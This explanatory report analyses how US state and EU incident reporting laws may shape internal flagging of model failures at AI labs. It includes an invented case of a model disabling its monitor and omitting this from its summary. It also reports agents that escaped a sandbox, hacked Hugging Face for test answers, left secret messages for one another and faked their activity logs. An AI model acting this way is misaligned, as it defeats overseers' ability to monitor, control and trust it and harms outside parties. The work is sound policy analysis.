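# How incident reporting laws may change internal reporting of model failures at AI labs

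## How model failures are reported inside AI labs

AI incident reporting laws require the companies that build the most capable models to report certain incidents to a public authority. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has its own rules under the AI Act. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, endorsed the California bill, it described one of the main duties as reporting critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

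A company can report only the model failures it knows about, and it learns of many of them through messages between employees. A tester writes that a model cheated, or an engineer reports that a filter let something through. Employees wrote such messages long before incident reporting laws existed, mostly to get problems fixed. Now the same message may trigger a legal deadline or reach a regulator. Nobody has yet measured whether that changes what employees write.

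An internal flag is any message, ticket or report in which someone at a developer tells colleagues that a model failed or behaved dangerously. Escalation means passing a flag to people with the authority to stop the model, fix the problem or report it. A reporting duty is the company's legal obligation to tell a public authority about an incident. A reporting trigger is the event or state of knowledge that makes the duty apply and from which the deadline is counted.

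### Where flags come from

Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased model. The model's task is to speed up a slow server, and a monitoring script records every command the model runs. The next morning a red-teamer, whose job is to attack models to find out how they misbehave, opens the log and sees that the last recorded command stopped the monitoring script. The model then finished the task and did not mention stopping the script in its summary.

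The case is invented and deliberately ambiguous. The server was a dummy and nobody was harmed. The model may have been evading oversight, which would be serious. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the Californian and European rules, includes evading a developer's controls under "loss of control". Alternatively, the script may have been using up processor time, and the model may have done exactly what the task asked.

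Red teams are one of several sources of flags. Developers also run scheduled evaluations. In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), "early warning evaluations" test how close a model is to a dangerous capability, and alert thresholds are meant to warn staff that it may reach that capability before the next full assessment. OpenAI lists automated monitoring, employee escalation, user complaints, regulators and the press among its detection channels. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, which tracks the company's voluntary commitments, names the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and the evaluation group METR as outside testers. Anthropic also runs bounty programs for people who find holes in its safety classifiers. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have anonymous channels for staff.

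Sources of internal failure reports differ in how much they depend on someone's willingness to write. An automated monitor logs events by default, while a red-teamer has to decide whether to report a problem and how strongly to word it. If reporting laws affect internal reports at all, the ones written by people seem most likely to change, although a company can also choose which evaluations to run.

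### From a chat message to a decision

The red-teamer first posts in the team's chat channel that the model killed the monitor and that it looks deliberate to her. Perhaps forty people can read the message as soon as she sends it, and nobody else can hold it back. Company chat does not capture everything that staff say to one another, however. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), which draws on accounts from a dozen employees, reports that after an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned in September 2026, AI researchers at several developers discussed the risks in office messaging channels, encrypted chats and private dinners. Those conversations were about the pace of AI development in general, not particular test results, but a worry raised only over dinner leaves no record for a colleague to look up later.

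An employee who reports a model failure in the tracking system opens a ticket that gives the model version and the test, includes the log, and briefly explains what she thinks happened. The safety team and anyone else with access to the tracker can read it. Whoever runs the queue can close it as a duplicate or as expected behavior, often for good reason. OpenAI wants most safety concerns to go through ordinary channels like this one. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) says the best place for them is often normal research, product and launch discussions, because resolving them takes a lot of context. So most of the record is presumably in tickets and chat, with rather little in whistleblower hotlines.

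The safety lead then rates the ticket. Under OpenAI's AI Safety Incident Response Plan, staff at this step decide whether the event counts as a safety incident, determine its severity and notify the relevant internal teams. OpenAI says the plan has a broad scope, with definitions chosen for operational use, so it covers more than the law makes reportable. In answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes an index of developers' safety practices, OpenAI mentioned escalation thresholds and on-call rotations. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster. These are the companies' own descriptions, and OpenAI's framework contains no severity scale that an outsider could use to check a rating. In the example, the lead rates the ticket "medium" and adds two sentences of reasons, which the response team can read.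 If the lead had rated it "low", the ticket would probably have stayed in a long queue without anyone suppressing it.

At this company, a ticket marked "medium" goes to a lawyer, who reads it, asks the red-teamer what evidence she has that the model acted deliberately, and writes a short memo for the safety lead and one executive. Hardly anyone else sees the memo. The lawyer can't close the ticket or halt the engineering work, but can advise people to wait for the facts before they write more, to continue in a restricted thread, or to choose different words. Employees have little reason to ignore this advice.

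The timing of lawyers' involvement in an incident matters a good deal. OpenAI describes legal analysis as coming after triage and investigation, but also as part of its response to an incident. It told the Future of Life Institute that its legal team coordinates closely with research, engineering and safety. It is unclear from this whether lawyers get involved before or after the engineers have written down what they found.

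The executive comes last and has to decide whether to change the model and whether to tell an authority. Developers have published a fair amount about who makes major decisions on models. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on the company's periodic risk reports and on the development and deployment plans that depend on them. They then share the decision and the internal feedback with the board and with a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. At Google DeepMind, a Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google (2026).

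Who decides whether to notify an authority is less clear. Anthropic handles incident response in a legal compliance framework separate from its voluntary policy. OpenAI names OpenAI OpCo LLC as the entity responsible for compliance in California, but doesn't name the person or team that decides whether an incident is reportable. In the example, the executive orders a fix to the test environment, lets testing resume, and accepts counsel's view that no reporting duty applies because the model was under test. Whether counsel is right depends on the wording of each statute. The written record is a decision note that perhaps five people can open, and only the chief executive or the board could overrule the decision.

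### Ways around the chain

If the red-teamer thinks that "medium" was far too low, at OpenAI she could go at any time to the Compliance team or to the Integrity Line, an anonymous channel that OpenAI (2026) says it introduced in April 2024. Compliance reviews her report with subject experts and shares it on a need-to-know basis. It may conclude that the right people have already made the decision, or it may take the matter to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee. OpenAI says this process is "not considered a formal investigation". For allegations of misconduct, the company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and promises an update within 30 days unless there are special circumstances, but it sets no such deadlines for safety concerns.

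Anthropic's staff have three reporting channels: an emergency alerting system for potentially harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for suspected violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy. A report that a model switched off a monitor during a test would probably fit best in the general forum, though not perfectly. Anthropic handles reports of policy violations most thoroughly. Staff can choose a recipient who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer, Anthropic commits to investigating and documenting each report, and the board receives quarterly updates on all of them, whether or not they prove true. On paper, reports of policy violations are therefore more likely to reach the board than reports of strange model behavior.

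Lawyers are part of these side channels too. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) invited staff to take concerns to any member of the legal team. Late in 2025, Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticized OpenAI's channels because they ran through the same lawyers who would have to respond on the company's behalf. Under OpenAI's 2026 policy, staff can still report misconduct to Legal, among other places, but safety concerns they escalate now go to Compliance. Not every developer has published its rules. In answers collected in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI linked to a public policy, Google pointed to a public code of conduct and several internal policies, and Anthropic said its policy was not yet public.

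### Candor, privilege and legal filtering

Candor means that staff promptly and plainly record what they saw and what they think it means. A red-teamer who writes "It looks deliberate" is being candid even if that guess turns out to be wrong. Without the guess, the safety lead would have little reason to open the log file.

A just culture is a workplace rule, familiar from aviation and hospitals, under which managers punish recklessness and concealment but not honest error. It is broader than a ban on retaliation. OpenAI promises to protect people who raise concerns in good faith, but a just culture would also protect a red-teamer who had mistakenly given the model permissions it should never have had. OpenAI partly does this, because its examples of misconduct include any violation of law but only intentional breaches of its AI safety policies.

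A lawyer would care about her wording mostly because of litigation discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents, including chat messages and tickets. (The deadline under SB 53 depends on "discovering" an incident, which is a different sense of the word.) If someone later sues over harm from this model, "it looks deliberate" could be used as evidence. A company that expects a lawsuit must preserve its records, so it can't delete the comment, and OpenAI lists failure to keep records under a legal hold as misconduct.

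Attorney-client privilege is the main exception. Opponents and authorities generally cannot demand confidential communications that a client and a lawyer exchanged so that the client could get legal advice. In the example, counsel's memo is very likely privileged, but the ticket very likely is not, because the red-teamer wrote it so that engineers would look at the model. Copying in a lawyer would not change that purpose. Privilege also does not cover the underlying facts, so she would still have to say under oath what the log showed. Because privilege depends on confidentiality, a privileged account of a failure tends to reach fewer of the people in the company who could learn from it.

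Legal filtering means changing whether, where or how people write internal flags to limit legal exposure rather than to improve accuracy or safety. Counsel might tell the team to phone before filing any more tickets about monitors, or move the discussion into a privileged thread that most of the engineers cannot open. Someone might also change "the model disabled the monitor" to "the monitor stopped during the task", even though the log contains the model's command to disable it.

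Much of the legal work on a flag is legitimate. If the red-teamer had written that the model "wanted to escape", counsel could fairly ask what in the log supports this, and the correction would improve the ticket. If she had pasted in a working method for breaking out of the test environment, restricting access to those lines would protect people outside the company. Someone also has to decide whether a reporting duty applies, and a lawyer can do that without changing the ticket. Anthropic similarly limits redactions in its finished risk reports. It allows them for legal obligations, trade secrets, public safety and privacy, but in the version for outside reviewers it removes only what legal prohibitions or the protection of its legal rights require. It says that sensitivity or the fear of a leak is not reason enough to remove more. It also promises to show the unredacted report to at least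 200 employees. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a comparable rule for raw tickets and chat.

The definition is hard to apply because it depends on purpose, and the same edit can serve either purpose. If the log had broken off without any command in it, "the monitor stopped during the task" would have been the more accurate sentence.

### Three positions

One view is that reporting duties will lead lawyers to filter internal reports, because every plain sentence about a failure could become evidence of what the company knew and when. A second is that the duties will strengthen internal reporting, because a company that must report by a deadline needs its staff to raise problems early. A third is that the duties are too narrow to change much, because few of the flags that staff write each week come close to meeting a reporting threshold.

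They disagree about facts that could in principle be checked. One is how often an ordinary flag, such as a monitor switched off in a test, comes close enough to a reporting trigger that someone calls a lawyer. Another is whether the lawyer arrives before or after the engineers have written their account. It is also unclear whether executives fear the penalty for a late or missing report more than a lawsuit that could use a frank ticket as evidence, and whether a red-teamer would write a chat message differently if she knew a regulator might one day read it.

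## What California, New York and Illinois require

How often an ordinary flag comes close to triggering a legal report depends first on how the statutes define an incident. California's definition matters most because SB 53 was the first law of its kind in the country, and Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that New York and Illinois define a reportable incident in the same terms.

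SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

### Four kinds of incident

According to the text of the act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each of these is a critical safety incident:

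1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materializes and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior.

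A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in the company's share price does not count as property damage. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft.

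This threshold is high. If a thief copied the weights of an unreleased model, the developer would not have to file an incident report with California under this act unless someone was hurt. The definition also excludes most near misses, in which serious harm could have followed but did not.

Red-teamers are most likely to encounter the fourth kind, because it requires no injury. In the invented case of the model that stopped a monitoring script, counsel advised that no reporting duty applied because the model was under test. That reason is too broad under SB 53, which excludes only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior". The test was designed to measure server speed, not to find out whether the model would disable its monitor. Counsel could better argue that the model wasn't deceptive, because it left its command in the log for anyone to read, or that stopping one script on a dummy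 server is weak evidence of a risk of mass casualties. The first argument is open to dispute because the model left the episode out of its summary. The advice may still be right, but to know that, counsel would need to find out whether the model acted deliberately, as the red-teamer wrote that it appeared to.

### Fifteen days from "discovering"

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of "discovering" it. SB 53 does not define that word or specify whose knowledge counts as the company's. In the monitor case, the company might discover the incident when the red-teamer reads the log, when the safety lead rates her ticket, or when the executive decides what the event was. If the executive decides three weeks after the red-teamer reads the log, the company is already late under the first interpretation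 but has its full 15 days left under the last. The ordinary meaning of "discover" favors the earlier dates, because people can discover something before they know what to call it. But the fourth kind of incident depends on deception and increased risk, and a log alone may not establish either.

A shorter deadline applies to emergencies. If a developer finds that a critical safety incident puts people in immediate danger of being killed or badly hurt, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require harm to have occurred already, so the rule would not obviously apply if a model were about to injure someone for the first time and had not deceived its developer.

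The report can be brief. It must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and it must state whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The developer may amend it after learning more. Developers and members of the public can submit reports through a portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

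Under SB 53, a report need not include the ticket, the log or the date when staff first noticed a problem. Cal OES must review the reports developers send, but the law gives it no power to demand the documents behind them. Filing a report therefore does not by itself show the state what a red-teamer wrote. The company must still explain in writing why the incident qualifies. For the fourth kind of incident, that means stating that a model deceived its developer and that catastrophic risk has increased.

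### Other duties and the penalties

Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and communicates to the office. In time the state may learn more about what red teams find from these summaries than from incident reports, because nothing has to go wrong before a developer sends one. But the developer writes the summary, and SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the assessment behind it.

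Each large developer must also publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and how its internal governance ensures that staff carry out these processes. The developer must comply with its framework, and breaking a commitment in it is a violation even if the act doesn't otherwise require that step. For example, if a framework said that staff must escalate any disabled monitor within a day, the state could enforce that rule, but it couldn't if the rule appeared only in an unpublished incident plan.

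One public dispute already concerns this clause. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). In its framework, OpenAI promises to place each new model in a risk tier for each of four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project found no such tiers in the documents for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that the framework describes how its existing practices align with regulatory requirements.

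SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about compliance with their own frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Earlier messages between staff would be natural evidence of whether a statement met both conditions.

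Only large frontier developers face penalties under the act. Fines depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the act sets no fine for failing to do so.

### Who can read a report, and what they can do with it

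Incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports to the state are exempt from California's Public Records Act, so a journalist or competitor can't obtain them with a records request. The exemption doesn't address litigation discovery, however, so someone suing the developer could still ask the company for its own copies and the underlying tickets.

Cal OES or the Attorney General may pass an incident report, or a report from an employee, to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, but they do not need the company's consent. According to CalMatters (2025), even lawmakers may receive copies that omit material companies claim as trade secrets. Internal-use summaries have stronger protection, because Cal OES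 must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know and they are not on the list of documents that officials may pass on.

SB 53 has no use protection, which would bar anyone from using a report or its contents to punish or sue whoever made the report. The Attorney General can read a company's report and sue the company over its contents. The act also leaves every existing legal remedy in place. Confidentiality keeps the report from the public but doesn't stop officials who read it from acting on it.

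### What the law gives to staff

SB 53 added sections 1107 to 1107.2 to California's Labor Code, which protect a "covered employee". AGORA's copy of the act defines this as an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The red-teamer very probably qualifies. An infrastructure engineer who happened to notice that the monitor had stopped probably does not, and a contractor is not an employee. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) complains that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. "Illusion" is a slight overstatement, since the sections expressly preserve the state's general whistleblower law, including for staff who are not covered employees and who report violations of SB 53. But the specific protections that follow cover only a small group.

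A developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for certain disclosures, or use a policy or contract to prevent such disclosures. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals either a violation of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The disclosure must also go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. Cal OES is not a listed recipient, although an employee could use its portal as a member of the public.

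Most flags start in ways that fit these conditions poorly. The red-teamer's first chat message went to perhaps forty people, many of whom had no authority over her or the problem. Her ticket reached the right people, but one disabled monitor may not have given her reasonable cause to believe there was a danger as large as the law requires. Section 1107.1 gives much less protection to the routine flags that make up most of the internal record than to a serious alarm raised with a manager.

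Large developers must also run an internal process through which covered employees can report such dangers or violations anonymously. To use this process, an employee needs only a good-faith belief. The company must update the person who reported every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. OpenAI's policy sets no deadlines for safety concerns, so these requirements add them for reports that qualify. Anthropic similarly updates its board each quarter on suspected violations of its scaling policy.

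The rules on proof favor the employee. In a retaliation lawsuit, she must show that her protected disclosure more likely than not contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. When deciding whether to order temporary relief while the case continues, the court must consider the "chilling effect" on other covered employees. If she wins, the court may make the company pay her lawyers. Every developer must tell covered employees about these rights, through a posted notice or in writing once a year.

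### The Hugging Face intrusion

SB 53's first hard case came in July 2026. Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, announced on July 16 that an autonomous agent had breached its systems, and OpenAI stated on July 21 that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off, when the agents got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

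Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a Cal OES deputy director, testified at an Assembly hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The office later told the outlet that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". In late August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, published an investigation that OpenAI had allowed them to carry out.

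The first three kinds of incident don't apply, because nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The agents had plainly escaped control in the everyday sense, but loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The event therefore qualifies only if it fits the fourth kind.

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The agents might have broken through barriers to solve the task without deceiving the company. The METR and Redwood investigation strengthened the case for deception. Mission Local reported that it found agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log comes close to the plain meaning of using a deceptive technique to subvert monitoring. Snow had given the state's view about two weeks before this evidence became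 public.

The next element is whether the behavior occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. That exclusion is narrower than KQED's report that SB 53 "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking ability on a set task in a closed environment, and Arnold and Llerena point out that there is no sign it was meant to produce an attack on an outside company. There is also no sign it was meant to produce faked logs. Arnold and Llerena consider this element arguably met, and the law's text supports them.

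Arnold and Llerena think the last element, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy. Any gain in capability makes a model somewhat more dangerous, and an intrusion with limited financial harm and no injuries falls far short of 50 casualties. One could reasonably reply that an unsupervised cyberattack and evasion of the developer's control are both on the statute's own list of catastrophic conduct, and that these agents did both, though on a smaller scale. The fourth kind of incident requires evidence of increased risk, not an actual catastrophe. It is unclear which reading a court would prefer. Arnold and Llerena conclude that reporting was arguably not required, which seems a fair description of the uncertainty. Snow's unqualified statement goes further than the text supports.

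Their broader objection is that SB 53 makes reporting depend on questions such as whether a model was deceptive or what an incident implies about risk. A company often can't answer these until it has investigated, and much of the reason for having reports is to help produce the answers.

If the duty did apply, the deadline is also debatable. Fifteen days from OpenAI's public statement would have ended on August 5, but the 15 days may have started earlier, because Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. Whether those early signs amounted to "discovering" an incident depends on who saw them and what they wrote. Those details matter most for internal reporting, but they remain unknown. The outside investigators could not pursue them because OpenAI limited them to the period from June 26 to July 13, and they agreed not to examine how well the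 company had investigated or fixed the problem.

The four items required in a report to Cal OES would not have answered the questions that Arnold and Llerena say outsiders still had in July. These included how secure the test environment was, how long OpenAI took to notice the breach, and whether staff had seen similar incidents before. The public's information came from Hugging Face, OpenAI's voluntary statements and the investigation OpenAI permitted.

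OpenAI faced official questions even though it may not have had a duty to report. California Attorney General Rob Bonta served the company with an investigative subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The subpoena is part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents, and the announcement does not accuse OpenAI of failing to report one. The company said it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Singh's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports that the Federal Trade Commission was also examining the industry and that attorneys general from 15 states had asked OpenAI about the hack. Authorities can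 therefore take an interest in frank internal messages about an incident whether or not SB 53 requires a report.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, applies from January 1, 2027. A developer must report within 72 hours instead of 15 days, but the change in trigger may matter more for internal flags. According to the statutory wording in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the 72 hours run from either a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred or the moment the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has.

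The second route makes it harder for a company to postpone the deadline by delaying its decision. If the red-teamer's ticket contained enough facts to support a reasonable belief, the 72 hours could start while the ticket was still in a queue, and the time stamp on the flag could become evidence of when they began. However, the wording does not broaden the definition. In a repeat of the Hugging Face case, OpenAI would not need to be certain that its agents had met every element, but it would still need grounds to believe that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

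New York has the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger, and a warning to the police does not replace the 72-hour report to the state. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Large developers must also register with DIGIT, an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which opened its portal on November 10, 2026. Every three months, they will send DIGIT summaries of risk from internal use.

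Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows two further differences. New York's regulator can write detailed rules, while California officials can only recommend changes to the definitions. California's act includes whistleblower protections, while New York's has a registration scheme instead. A red-teamer in New York would therefore work under a stricter deadline but without the internal channel and monthly updates that SB 53 guarantees her counterpart in California. METR (2026) adds that New York expects more detail in the published safety frameworks but finds the two laws otherwise quite similar.

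Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in mid-2026, and it takes effect at the start of 2027. The state's emergency management and homeland security agency administers it in consultation with the Attorney General, according to KPMG. The law's distinctive requirement is an independent audit of whether developers comply. This could affect internal reporting more than another deadline would, because an auditor might ask how staff handled flags that the company chose not to report. A regulator who receives a four-item report sees only what the company chose to include. It is not yet clear how far auditors will look into tickets and chat.

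### The position in December 2026

SB 53's incident definition and its 15-day deadline have not changed. In August OpenAI called for amendments that would cover models under training or evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. A federal bill, FRONTIER, would override the incident reporting rules of all three states. The state's recommendations in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published in November, include expanding incident reporting and giving officials power to order an emergency shutdown. The Legislature would have to approve these proposals, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Governor Gavin Newsom has also signed SB 813, on independent organizations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which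 creates a register of AI auditors. As his office describes them, neither changes the duty to report incidents.

When Mission Local asked about the Hugging Face case, Newsom's spokesperson said SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The act's provision for updates requires the Department of Technology to recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not the definition of a critical safety incident.

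No developer is publicly known to have filed a critical safety incident report in California or to have been penalized under SB 53. This is weak evidence about compliance, because companies can file confidentially. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said there that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, lists getting the government sufficient information on serious incidents among California's remaining tasks.

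Starting January 1, 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for reports from covered employees. Both will contain only anonymized and aggregated information. If the first Cal OES report shows no incidents, outsiders will not be able to tell whether none occurred, whether companies read the definition as narrowly as the state did in August, or whether the relevant flags never reached anyone who could report them.

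## What the European Union requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act imposes a second set of reporting duties on developers that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk" in Europe. Systemic risk means a risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely. According to CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, the article currently covers models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

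According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, these companies must "keep track of, document, and report" relevant information about serious incidents and possible ways to correct them. They must report "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate. The article therefore covers companies' internal records as well as their reports to authorities. It also requires companies to conduct and document adversarial testing, the work red-teamers do, so some of their findings must be written down even if nothing has gone wrong.

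### What counts as a serious incident

The definition in the European Commission's *Article 3* covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

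The EU definition covers more kinds of harm than California's. A single death to which a chatbot indirectly contributed could count, whereas SB 53 counts a single death only if it resulted from unauthorized access to the weights or from a loss of control. But the EU has no counterpart to California's category for models that deceive their developer without hurting anyone. In the invented case of the model that stopped a monitoring script, the developer would have nothing to report under Article 55, even if the model had acted deliberately, because nobody was harmed.

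There is little official guidance on the definition. The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), a consultation draft, notes that the Act does not define a plain "incident" and creates no duty to report one. But the law firm Freshfields points out that the draft covers only high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and does not address the separate duty in Article 55.

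The definition also doesn't quite match Article 55, because it refers to an AI system, while Article 55 binds companies that make models. Recital 115 connects the two by describing a duty to report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital can't create a duty by itself.

### Models that are still under test

The word "development" in that recital matters because red-teamers often work on models that nobody outside the company can use yet. Article 3's definition of a general-purpose model excludes any model used for research, development or prototyping before it goes on the market. On a literal reading, a company would have no Article 55 duties for such a model.

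In October 2026 the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other companies, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these cases. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

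The text more plainly supports the lawyers' reading. The official's reading draws support from Recital 115 and from a part of Article 55 that requires companies to assess risks stemming from a model's development. No court has settled the matter. Under either reading, nobody has to report most of the failures that red teams flag, because those failures stay inside the test environment. The readings lead to different results when containment fails, and staff may not know at first whether it has.

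### The Code of Practice

Article 55 does not specify what a report must contain or how many days count as "undue delay." The EU left those details to a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published on July 10, 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter, written by Samwald, Bengio and other independent experts appointed by the Commission, sets out ten commitments for companies with the most advanced models. Commitment 9 covers serious incidents.

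OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI are among the 21 companies that signed the whole Code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign, and it is not on the list. The chapter covers only models with systemic risk, so many of the signatories have no duties under it. Its chairs drafted it on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to their statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

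Signing the Code changes how a company proves that it complies. Article 55 binds both OpenAI, which signed, and Meta, which did not, but a signatory can point to the Code, while a company that stays out has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance. The Code itself states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. CSET therefore overstates the benefit of signing when it describes it as a "presumption of conformity", which Article 55 reserves for formal European technical standards. A signatory that reported a week late would not automatically have broken the law, though it would struggle to argue that there was no undue delay.

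### What a company has to write down

Under Commitment 9, a company must track, document and report at least nine things about a serious incident, to the best of its knowledge:

1. when the incident started and ended;
2. the harm, and who suffered it;
3. the chain of events that led to it;
4. which model was involved;
5. what material exists that shows the model's involvement;
6. what the company has done or intends to do in response;
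7. what, if anything, it recommends that the authorities do;
8. a root cause analysis, covering the model's outputs, the inputs behind them, and any safeguards that failed or that someone got around;
9. any patterns from monitoring after release that can reasonably be connected to the incident, such as data on near misses.

The first report needs only items 1 to 7, and if the company doesn't yet know something, it has to record that in the report. The deadline depends on what happened:

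| Result of the incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-copying of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The deadlines run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The duty also applies if the company suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm. This is closer to New York's "reasonable belief" than to California's "discovering", which is undefined. Neither the Code nor SB 53 specifies whose awareness counts as the company's. The Code also allows exceptions in "exceptional circumstances", which it does not define.

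The five-day category covers cybersecurity breaches, but Article 3 of the Act does not list them among the four results that make an incident serious. Because the Code gives the Act's definitions priority over its own wording, a lawyer could argue that a breach is reportable only if it also caused one of those results, such as serious harm to property. The more natural reading of the Code is that a serious breach is reportable by itself.

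Suppose the company in the invented example releases its model, and months later the model stops a monitoring process at a water utility and permanently damages the control system. An engineer reads the utility's logs and writes in chat that this looks like the failure the red-teamer found. That message could show that the company suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the damage, which would leave it two days to file. The message would also lead investigators to the old ticket, which they would need for the root cause analysis. If someone had changed the ticket to "the monitor stopped during the task", the investigators might never have connected the two failures.

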